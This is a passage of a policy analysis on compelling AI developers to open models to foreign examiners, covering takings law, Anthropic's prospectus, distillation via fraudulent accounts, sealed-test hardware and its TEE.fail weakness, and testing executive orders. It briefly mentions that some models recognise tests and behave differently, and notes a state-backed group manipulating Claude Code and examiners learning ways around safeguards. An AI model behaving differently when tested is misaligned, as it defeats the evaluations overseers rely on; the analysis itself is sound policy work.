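If Congress does authorise access, a developer's best argument against it comes from the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". The main precedent is the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto.

Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency to get its pesticides approved. The law allowed the agency to use some of these data when it considered competitors' applications and to disclose some to the public. Monsanto argued that this took its property. The court agreed that trade secrets are property if state law treats them as such. It reasoned that the value of a secret lies in excluding others from it, so the owner loses the property itself when the government discloses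 the secret.

Whether the government had taken the property depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed the data over. The law had changed twice, so the court gave different answers for three periods. The last column below extrapolates the court's reasoning to AI.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law told it | Ruling on later use or disclosure | Similar case for an AI model |
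|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | Nothing that guaranteed secrecy | No taking | A developer shares material with officials without a promise of secrecy |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | The agency would keep marked trade secrets confidential | A taking, if it broke that promise | A developer lends officials its weights under a confidentiality agreement |
| After September 1978 | The agency could use and disclose data on stated terms | No taking | A law warns developers before release that foreign inspectors may study their models |

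Closed weights probably qualify as trade secrets, because they are valuable and their owners guard them. A developer that publishes its weights has no trade secret in them. For closed models, the third row implies that Congress has an incentive to act early, since an advance warning would weaken every later claim.

A warning has limits. The court stressed that Monsanto had submitted its data voluntarily in exchange for permission to sell pesticides. American developers do not generally need a licence to sell a model, so a law that simply ordered them to open their weights would offer nothing in exchange. Congress could require a licence and make open weights a condition of it, but in Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), a case about raisins, the court held that selling produce is not a special benefit for which the government may demand property. A developer would say the same about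 selling AI. The government would answer that a model capable of attacking computer networks is dangerous in the way a pesticide is and produce is not, and it might well win.

The foreign recipient also strengthens the developer's case. The 1978 pesticide law barred the agency from knowingly giving companies' data to foreign and multinational pesticide producers, so Monsanto's loss did not include the foreign disclosure an AI company would fear most. A developer could hardly enforce a confidentiality agreement against a foreign intelligence service, so a court might find that supervised study by such a service ends the secret, even though the same study by an American laboratory would not.

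That choice could greatly change how much the government owes. In the earlier invented example, the secrets are worth $10 billion and inspection carries a 2 per cent chance of a leak. If a court decided that inspection destroyed the secret, the government would owe up to $10 billion. If the court counted only the added risk, the government would owe about $200 million. If the court required proof of a leak, the government might never pay anything, because a developer would struggle to show that the inspection had improved a rival's next model. At level 5, where the foreign state receives a copy of the weights, treating the secret as destroyed is the most natural answer.

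The court held in Monsanto that a company normally cannot get an injunction against a taking that the law authorises if it can sue for compensation afterwards. The Fifth Amendment would therefore entitle the developer to compensation, but would not let it block a government willing to pay. To stop the inspection beforehand, the developer would have to show that no law authorised it. The Trade Secrets Act would help, since it makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose business secrets without legal authority. The developer would have much more room to argue that the inspection was unauthorised under a vague statute like the Defense Production Act than under an explicit new law.

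The delay from a court fight may be enough to defeat a deal. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to rule on Anthropic's first petition, even on an accelerated schedule, and the company released three versions of Mythos in that time. If a judge suspended an order to open one of those models to a rival state, as Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, the rival state might no longer want to see the model by the time the government won the case.

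## Anthropic's prospectus and the costs of opening a model

A court that awarded a developer compensation for an inspection would have to estimate what the company had lost. Anthropic published some information for such an estimate on 26 October 2026, in the prospectus for its initial public offering. American law requires a prospectus to describe the main risks to the business, and investors can sue over a serious omission. Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that this price valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

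### What Anthropic told investors

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta when each went public. The length is weak evidence of how dangerous the business is, because every warning gives a company legal protection and adding one has little downside. The section lists losses Anthropic considers possible without showing how likely it thinks they are.

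According to Zhou's (2026) summary in *The China Clause*, Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that the US government is paying more attention to AI companies' contacts with Chinese state actors. It also warned that it could face regulatory action, damage to its reputation and lost business if it failed to keep foreign states from using or misusing its technology, or if people merely believed that it had failed.

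Even access that Washington had approved could do that kind of harm. The approval might not matter to customers who learned that Chinese officials had studied Claude, or to a later Congress. The source code reviews that alarmed Congress in 2018 had been legal when the software companies agreed to them.

Anthropic also has a particular reason to distrust a Chinese examiner. It told investors that in September 2025 it had determined with "high confidence" that a hacking group backed by the Chinese state had manipulated Claude Code, its programming tool. The group had tried to break into about 30 targets around the world and succeeded with a few. Zhou points out that the attribution is Anthropic's own. But its directors would act on what they believe, so the attribution matters to a negotiation even if Beijing rejects it.

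An inspection would also have to comply with American rules on exports and data. Export regulations can require authorisation before people of certain nationalities see technology or source code, even inside the United States. A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 restricts the transfer of certain data to partners, suppliers and others with links to China, which might affect an examiner who wanted to read records of Claude's use. Washington could permit an inspection that it had arranged itself, but Anthropic would probably want that permission in writing, because it told investors that its compliance measures had not always worked and that it had reported some breaches to the authorities.

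The most telling item is that Anthropic delayed the main training of a new model by more than a month to better protect its weights, which it described as valuable targets for state espionage, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The delay is better evidence than the warning that the company takes theft seriously, because issuing a warning takes little effort, while losing a month is a serious setback when competitors are moving fast.

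Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic also feared its public positions might lead its own government to investigate it, enforce rules selectively, or treat it worse in awarding contracts or deciding staff visas. The company listed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, the possible return of export controls, and antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom as further risks. An administration could use any of these to press a company that refused foreign access, and few of them would need a new law. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) after the June export order that investors should have seen government intervention coming.

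Accounts of the filing differ on nationalisation. Nolan lists it among the political risks, whereas Porcaro (2026) wrote in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that Anthropic may have left out the risk of a cheap government seizure. Both could be right if the company mentioned nationalisation only in general terms. Seizing the company would be a clumsy way to obtain foreign access, because the government would have to compensate the owners of the whole company to open a single model and would still need the staff to run it.

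### Who pays if something goes wrong

An inspection could cause Anthropic a larger loss than a leaked secret would. Suppose an examiner learns a way around Claude's safeguards, the method spreads, and criminals use it to shut down a hospital network. The victims could sue Anthropic much more easily than they could sue the state whose examiner leaked it. Anthropic told investors that no single insurer might be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that potentially even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" could not.

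The government could take over this risk. Under a 1958 law, the president can authorise agencies to indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks, such as nuclear accidents, when this helps national defence. Covering a foreign inspection would be a new use of that law, and a developer would want the indemnity agreed before the examiners arrived.

A willing developer might ask the government to compel it, because the Defense Production Act protects companies from liability when they obey an order but not when they volunteer. The two sides could therefore privately agree on an order that looks hostile. An analyst who saw only the order might wrongly conclude that the government had overcome a veto.

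### What the directors owe to shareholders

Shareholders might complain that the directors had put the company's most valuable asset at risk. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh more than profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists three things they have to balance: shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

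Delaware law, under which Anthropic is incorporated, makes that balance hard to challenge. Directors fulfil the duty if they are informed, have no personal stake in the decision, and decide something that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, so almost any investment fund could sue, though few would win.

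The directors could therefore defend either granting or refusing a request for foreign access. They could say that letting a rival state examine Claude makes a reckless race less likely, or that it would help an authoritarian government catch up. Both arguments appeal to the company's purpose. But the directors could not credibly tell a president that their duty to investors forbids them to cooperate. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic also warned buyers that its directors' responsibilities may conflict with shareholders' financial interests. That warning weakens any later complaint from shareholders.

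Other companies have this freedom too. Since October 2025, OpenAI's main company has had the same legal form as Anthropic. The directors of an ordinary Delaware company also have wide discretion if they can connect a decision to the company's long-term interests, and good relations with the government would usually count as such an interest.

Being listed makes it harder to keep an arrangement quiet, because a listed company normally has to tell investors about an important agreement outside its ordinary business. Securities rules exempt information that the government has classified, so an inspection could stay secret, but only if the government classified it.

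### How much pressure investors can apply

Anthropic's investors have little power to vote out directors who accept or refuse foreign access. The company divided its shares into classes with very different rights:

| Holder | Class | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | T | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| The seven founders, through a jointly held company | F (one share) | 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, including the other directors |
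| Employees other than the founders | E | A vote on a few matters |
| The public | A | One vote per share |
| Mainly business partners | N | No vote, except where the law requires one |

The trust's members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company and to know about fields such as AI safety and national security, so they might judge a foreign inspection more by its effect on safety than on profit. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, Anthropic's employees would have a formal share in the decision about an inspection, whereas the Google employees who opposed Project Maven could only protest or threaten to leave.

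The shares sold in November amount to roughly 6 per cent of the company, and public shareholders could not outvote the founders even if they all voted together. Anthropic warned that voting shareholders may find it hard to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Founders also control most of the votes at Meta and at Google's parent company, Alphabet, through shares with ten votes each. More developers are going public. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, listed in June 2026, and OpenAI should follow in 2027, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026).

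Investors can still put financial pressure on Anthropic. The company has committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Mowshowitz put its funds at $131 billion before the offering, which added about $118 billion before fees. Together, these sums would cover little more than a quarter of the commitments. Revenue will have to pay for much of the rest, but the company may also need to borrow or sell more shares, and both become more expensive if investors lose confidence.

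Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies bought $26 billion of class N shares alongside the public offering. The shares carry no votes, but some of these companies may have more influence than the voting shareholders, because several of them supply the chips or computing power on which Anthropic depends. These suppliers also have secrets of their own inside its data centres, so they might object to foreign examiners even if Anthropic did not.

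### Why even plain answers worry a developer

Even black-box access can expose a developer to distillation. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Anthropic, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In April the White House also accused Chinese organisations of large-scale distillation of American models.

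The 16 million exchanges average fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. That helps to explain why such campaigns are hard to spot. An official examination could produce as many exchanges as one of these campaigns. Testing three versions of a model on 500 tasks, with each task repeated 100 times to get reliable results, would produce 150,000 exchanges, as many as Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek.

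The comparison has limits because distillers and examiners want different answers. Distillers mainly want good worked solutions to ordinary programming and reasoning problems. Examiners looking for dangerous abilities would ask about weapons or hacking, and a developer could restrict their questions to those subjects and keep a record of them. But examiners often need a version of the model with its safeguards off, and a developer would be especially reluctant to let a rival state collect that version's answers on hacking.

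Anthropic's figures count exchanges, so they do not show how much the three companies' models improved or how many months of work the companies saved. The accusation also comes from a competitor that has campaigned for tougher restrictions on China and holds most of the evidence. Distillation is an ordinary method, and Anthropic acknowledges that leading developers use it on their own models. It complained that the three companies had broken its terms of service and evaded its ban on use from China.

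The alleged campaigns also did not need official access. If Chinese developers could already collect 16 million exchanges in secret, another 150,000 from an authorised examiner would add less than 1 per cent, and refusing the examiner would protect very little. This argument has weakened since February. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data that distillers harvest by about 90 to 99 per cent. As a developer gets better at blocking secret collection, official access becomes more valuable to a distiller. Defences that detect suspicious accounts would also do nothing about an examiner whose account the developer had approved.

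### When a secret stops being one

American law protects information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. The Supreme Court stated in the Monsanto case that disclosing a secret to someone with no duty of confidentiality ends that protection. Companies can still show secrets to suppliers and outside auditors who have promised to keep them confidential.

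Closed weights fit this definition of a trade secret, but a model's answers fit it badly, because the developer sells them to anyone who pays. The law also allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly. It forbids "improper means" such as theft, bribery and misrepresentation, so Anthropic could argue that companies using fraudulent accounts had used such means. It could not make that argument against an examiner it had invited. Trade secret law might not protect a developer that agreed even to black-box access, so the developer would need a contract banning distillation.

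A foreign state can sign such a contract, but a developer would struggle to enforce it. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 generally shields other states from lawsuits in American courts, with exceptions for commercial activity and for states that waive their immunity. An inspection under a treaty is hard to describe as commercial activity, so the developer would need an explicit waiver. States sometimes give waivers, for example when they borrow from foreign banks. Even with a waiver, a developer that won in court might find few assets to seize, because the law protects much of what a government owns abroad.

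Proving a leak would be even harder. A chemical company that suspects one can at least look for a rival plant using its process. If a Chinese developer released a better model six months after an inspection, Anthropic would have to show that the improvement came from information the examiners leaked rather than from the developer's own research, distillation or published papers.

A deposit would be more useful to the developer than a promise. The foreign state could place money with a bank in a third country, which would pay the developer if an agreed panel found a breach. A breach would still be hard to prove, but the panel could apply a looser standard than a court, and the developer would not have to pursue the state's assets abroad to collect. Few governments would want outsiders to judge their intelligence services, so the home government might have to provide the deposit.

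### What a lead is worth

A leading developer earns money from being ahead because customers who want the strongest model will pay more for it, and many will switch when a competitor overtakes it. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic's revenue grew 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. He considers this slow for the company and attributes it partly to a period when its models compared less well with their rivals. He also mentions claims that people use AI less in summer, so the slowdown is only weak evidence of what a lead is worth.

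Anthropic's overall profit is a poor measure of what its lead is worth. Rijo reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, on revenue of $17 billion, after spending $5 billion on short-term computing. By that measure, the lead would have had negative value in the third quarter. A better measure is how much lower Anthropic's profit would be without the lead.

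The following calculation is an illustration, and apart from the revenue figure its numbers are invented. Revenue of $17 billion a quarter is about $5.7 billion a month. Suppose that $1 billion of this comes from customers who chose Claude because it was ahead, and that half of the $1 billion remains after the cost of serving them. The lead then earns $500 million a month. The expected loss from an inspection is

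monthly profit from the lead × months of lead lost × probability of a leak.

Adding $20 million for staff time gives the compensation that would leave the company no worse off:

| Access | Months lost if there is a leak | Probability of a leak | Expected loss | Compensation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2: queries | 1 | 10% | $50 million | $70 million |
| Level 4: supervised study of the weights | 4 | 5% | $100 million | $120 million |
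| Level 5: a copy of the weights | 12 | 50% | $3 billion | $3.02 billion |

A government could easily afford the first two sums and might hesitate over the third. But the results depend heavily on the probability of a leak, which nobody has measured for an inspection of this kind. A developer that put it at 20 per cent for supervised study would want $420 million, and an official could not show that the estimate was wrong. The two sides could therefore fail to agree on a price even if both negotiated honestly.

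Anthropic's decision to delay training gives a rough check on these numbers. If a month of lead is worth $500 million and the theft of its weights would cost 12 months of lead, or $6 billion, then a month's delay pays for itself only if it cuts the chance of theft by more than 8 percentage points. Either delaying one stage of training cost less than a month of lead, or the company considered theft quite likely, or it cared about more than its profits, such as what a thief might do with the model. In the last case, it would not accept $120 million on the basis of this calculation alone.

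The cost to Anthropic also depends on who gets access. Anthropic does not serve Chinese-controlled companies, so it has no sales there to lose. But it would lose money if a Chinese developer used what the examiners had learned to win customers in Europe or India, or to publish an open-weight model that anyone could use, including Anthropic's American rivals. If OpenAI and Google had to open their models on the same terms, Anthropic would at least keep its position relative to them. Anthropic appears to take a similar view of safety measures. According to Mowshowitz, it will admit embedded evaluators on its own but wants the rest of a set of measures called "Pacing the Frontier" to apply across the industry.

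Shareholders might react to the news more strongly than the calculation would justify. A 1 per cent fall in the share price would cut about $15 billion from the value of a $1.5 trillion company, 125 times the compensation for supervised study. Such a fall would not be unusual for a stock that opened 34 per cent above its offer price, and it might soon reverse, but managers paid partly in shares would notice it.

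### Could technology remove the objection?

A government could reply that the examiners need never see anything secret. Several technical designs would let a developer prove facts about a model without revealing it. Most of them rely on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A test would go roughly as follows:

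1. The developer and the examiner agree on the testing software, and each checks its code.
2. The developer loads the encrypted weights into the protected area, and the examiner loads its encrypted questions.
3. The chip runs the test and signs a statement identifying the exact software and weights it used.
4. Only the agreed result, such as a score, leaves the protected area.

The developer does not see the questions, so it cannot train the model to pass, and the examiner sees neither the weights nor the answers. The examiner gets only test results, which is level 1 on the ladder of access, but has much better reason to believe them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype of this kind that ran standard tests on Llama 3.1. The trial showed that the method can work. It put no secret weights at risk of theft, because Meta had already published them.

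Protected areas are not yet safe against a state with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a computer's memory and extracted secret keys from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD processors. Because the attack requires physical access, the machine's location matters. Chinese engineers might extract the weights from a machine in Beijing, while an American agency might forge the signed statement from one in California, leaving the Chinese examiners no reason to trust the score. Guards from both countries could watch a machine in a third country, but both countries would still have to trust the American company that designed its chips.

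The signature can prove that a certain set of weights produced the score, but not that those weights belong to the developer's strongest model. A developer could submit last year's model or keep a better one in an undeclared building. Finding hidden models requires monitoring data centres and chips as well as testing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to do this. Some are built into chips or attached to them, while others rely on people, such as whistleblowers. They conclude that states could eventually check on one another without revealing secrets, but that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested under attack.

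A sealed test also loses much of the value of deep access. Good examiners follow up strange answers, change their questions and retrain the model to uncover hidden behaviour. They can do little of this if they see only a score, but letting the software release more information increases the developer's exposure again. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which a score alone would not reveal.

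Even so, partial protection could be worth a lot in a negotiation. If a sealed test cut the chance of a leak in the supervised case from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the compensation the company would need would fall from $120 million to $30 million. The company would have to believe the lower figure, so trials on a model that someone badly wants to steal would be more persuasive than another prototype.

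Encryption would not reassure customers who dislike the idea of Chinese examiners, keep Congress from changing its mind, or win over founders who object to helping Beijing at all. A government could therefore learn more about a developer's objection by offering it a sealed test. If the company accepted, the objection was probably about secrecy. If it refused a test that its own engineers considered safe, the government would know that better encryption would not change its answer.

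## Lobbying over model testing and chip sales to China

A developer that dislikes requests for access can refuse each one, or it can persuade its government to ask for less. Several technology leaders did the latter in May 2026, when President Trump was about to sign an order on testing AI models before release. The order he signed in June gave officials less time with each model. It concerned only the US government's own access, but the government can hardly promise China access to models that it has no right to examine itself.

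Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train AI, lobbied in the other direction, urging Washington to let China buy more of them. By January 2026 it had won much of what it asked for.

### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with its predecessor in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to share models before release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. No law required any of the five to agree. Burg's *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models* reports that Microsoft and Anthropic also work with Britain's AI Security Institute.

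Kahn (2026) notes in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that CAISI's staff may not have the classified information or hacking expertise needed to judge a model like Mythos. The intelligence agencies wanted to take over responsibility for testing from the Commerce Department, which wanted to keep it. A draft executive order gave national security agencies a larger role. Under it, developers could voluntarily submit their most advanced models up to 90 days before release.

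### How 90 days became 30

On 19 May officials briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI, a smaller American developer, on the plan, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI indicated that they favoured voluntary vetting. The length of the review was more contentious, and The Portland Medium reported that some of the companies wanted a shorter one, such as 14 days.

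Trump called off the signing on 21 May, when some of the invited executives were already travelling to the ceremony. Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had spoken to him since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Earlier that week, Sacks had reportedly said he would not oppose the order.

Kahn, citing Politico, reports that he argued voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice and slow down releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. The first argument is plausible even though the draft didn't require anyone to take part. Once the leading developers submit their models, a developer that declines may look reckless to customers and officials, so waiting for the government could become routine. The second argument is a prediction about politics, and a voluntary order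 can't prevent a later administration from making vetting compulsory.

Trump gave a simpler reason, that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, replied that Chinese AI companies grew rapidly after Beijing had regulated them. That counts against the idea that any regulation would cripple AI companies, but it does not show that a 90-day wait would not have hurt American developers.

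The order's supporters recovered quickly. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, with reviving the order alongside Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling officials that more powerful models were coming and that the White House could not delay an order indefinitely. Trump signed it on 2 June, after deciding that enough of the industry accepted a 30-day review.

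Accounts differ on what else the lobbying changed. According to WIRED, officials changed little of substance apart from the review period. A source told Axios (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026) that Sacks had also kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted to make it mandatory, and that he and Ryan Baasch, an economic adviser at the White House, had pushed for a clause against licensing. But Kahn had described the May draft as voluntary too, so Sacks may have been defending a feature it already had. A mandatory scheme was a real possibility, since Kevin Hassett, another economic adviser, had talked in May of vetting AI models much as the government vets new drugs.

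The campaign's best-documented effect is the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30, which reduces what examiners can find. If a team needs ten days to set up its tests, a 90-day review leaves 80 days for testing and a 30-day review leaves 20, a quarter as many.

### What the order says

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) counts the 30 days back from the day a developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", although news reports usually count them back from public release. The developer and the government together choose these organisations, which receive early access mainly to protect critical infrastructure. An allied testing body that joined as a trusted partner would therefore normally get access after the Americans. When the draft still allowed 90 days, a source told Axios that it was unclear whether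 a developer could show the model to allied governments during that period. This is still unclear in the signed order.

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using a classified measure of their hacking ability. Sacks wanted the order to cover only models that are a marked advance in hacking, such as Mythos, not every small update, according to a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*.

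The clause against licensing states only that nothing "in this section" authorises a compulsory licence to develop or release a model, so it doesn't limit the government's powers under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers to impose the June export directive on Anthropic. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reported that critics called the directive licensing by another name.

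### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary scheme with developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the White House presented the final version on 4 August to a group that also included Meta and Nvidia, and that the companies present accepted it. Axios reported in September that officials had not let them scan or photograph the document, so participants had been relying largely on memory.

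The White House has not published the framework. What outsiders know comes from the June order and from people who attended the meetings:

| Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, neither of which the framework clearly defines |
| Open models | Excluded |
| Stage of development | As close to release as possible |
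| Reviewers | Officials from several agencies |
| Security | Storage in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses the model |
| Confidentiality | The order calls for terms on secrecy, insider risk, intellectual property and permitted use, but their wording is secret |
| Foreign governments | Unknown |

Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan thinks this may mean the developer's own staff. If so, the restriction is a larger concession than the 30 days, because developers use unreleased models in their own work. The phrase could also refer to government employees, in which case the restriction protects the developer.

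Smaller developers complained that they had no part in this. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported concern that companies outside the meetings would not volunteer for a review they knew too little about. Some developers of open models feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. Others saw an advantage in escaping the review, because companies trying to catch up would face fewer obstacles.

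In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and encourage regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the officials who oversee it. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued for the document. Companies returned edits to the draft, but outsiders cannot tell what those edits changed without seeing both versions, so capture remains a reasonable suspicion.

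At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls, but testing remained voluntary. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

On 16 October Politico published an AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would have let the government block a model only if it convinced a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress and objected that it would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that it would revise it. Like the export directive, a power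 to block models would not have required a developer to give foreign examiners access.

### What Washington can promise abroad

Suppose that American officials promised a foreign state access to the next leading model from each of three developers, and that each developer was 80 per cent likely to agree voluntarily. If the decisions were independent, the chance that all three agreed would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. A careful negotiator would not sign a promise that had only about an even chance of being kept, and a careful counterpart would offer little in return for it.

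Officials would already have test results to share, but developers submit their models on conditions of confidentiality and permitted use. If officials passed results to Beijing against a developer's wishes, the developer could stop submitting models, ending both Washington's early view of them and Beijing's. A government that could compel testing would not face that threat.

The published accounts do not make clear whether the framework allows results to be shared abroad. They cover whether foreign governments can be trusted partners with early access to the models themselves, but leave that open too. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond. Foreign negotiators who cannot read the framework cannot check what the Americans are free to offer.

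Officials control their own testing methods and could exchange them without asking any developer. The testing-practice exchanges on the US-China agenda of autumn 2026 fit within what officials control. But the June order limits what they can share, because it classifies the tests for hacking ability, which the government cares about most. The government imposed that restriction, and it would remain even if every developer supported openness.

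Even a voluntary scheme is more useful abroad than none. WIRED reported that Bessent had put off exploring a similar cross-border framework with China until the administration settled its domestic policy, and that the June order freed him to begin. Lobbying therefore seems to have delayed a diplomatic initiative by at least the 12 days between the cancelled signing and the date the order was signed. Each country could also test its own developers' models and tell the other that it had done so. The other would have to take much of this on trust, but no company would have to admit foreigners.

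American officials can download China's open models, so they have less need of such an exchange for them. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for those models, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China*.

### Nvidia's chips

Unlike a developer guarding its weights, Nvidia wanted to sell its product to China, and the US government was stopping it. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier export controls. In practice, this banned the chip. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter before the ban took hold, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

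Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that the ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, and that America benefited when developers around the world built on its technology. He met Trump in July 2025, and within days Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. In August Trump said that the company would pay the government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China, and that Huang had bargained him down from 20 per cent.

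The same pattern followed with the H200, a much more powerful chip. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider applications case by case. Its conditions included testing in the United States and a cap on sales to China at half the volume Nvidia sold to American customers. The government would collect its share as a tariff when the chips entered the United States for testing, probably to get around the Constitution's ban on export taxes.

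In this case the company paid the government, whereas in the earlier invented example the government paid a company to accept a deal. Suppose Nvidia sold $10 billion of H200 chips that cost it $4 billion. A 25 per cent share would give the government $2.5 billion and leave Nvidia $3.5 billion, far more than it would earn under a ban. The payment also gave the administration something to show critics, although it did not address their objection that China would gain computing power.

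Beijing then discouraged the purchases:

| Period | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Stops sales of the H20 | |
| July and August 2025 | Promises licences and asks for 15 per cent | Questions Nvidia about possible back doors and discourages H20 purchases |
| September 2025 | | Again tells companies not to buy Nvidia chips |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Opens the way for the H200 and asks for 25 per cent | Reportedly holds up the H200 at customs, then approves some purchases |

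ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* records the September instruction from China's internet regulator. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20 chips in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so a 15 per cent share of that revenue would have been $7.5 million. In late February 2026, the company told investors that it had still earned nothing from the H200 in China and did not know whether Beijing would allow imports.

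China may have wanted to protect Huawei's market, feared that the chips contained hidden controls, or hoped that showing reluctance would lead to an offer of better chips. Its instructions to buyers would be the same in each case. Whatever the reason, Washington will not get much from Beijing in return for a concession that Beijing tells its own companies not to use.

Trump took technology executives to the Beijing summit in May 2026, as Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026) noted, and Huang was among them. Huang's presence shows that he had access to the president, but it is weak evidence that he changed policy there, since the main decisions on the H200 were already four months old.

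Nvidia's lobbying widened what Washington could offer China because only government permission was missing on the American side. Once the government lifted its limit on chip sales, Nvidia would sell the chips to make money. Government permission alone would not give Chinese examiners access to an AI model, because the developer would not make a sale by letting them in.

### Did the lobbying cause the changes?

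In the testing case, Trump cancelled the ceremony within hours of calls from Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg, which is good evidence that they influenced the delay. But a source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation", so the callers may have encouraged a president who was already looking for a way out. The change from 90 days to 30 is firmer evidence of influence, because it matches a specific complaint from companies and leaves the rest of the draft mostly intact.

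Sacks is a venture capitalist, but he was also the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and has since co-chaired the president's council on science and technology, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. If he counts as part of the government, its retreat on model testing owed less to companies than the headlines suggested. He had also defended chip sales to China while in office, so both policies moved towards what one presidential adviser wanted, which makes it harder to credit the companies with either change.

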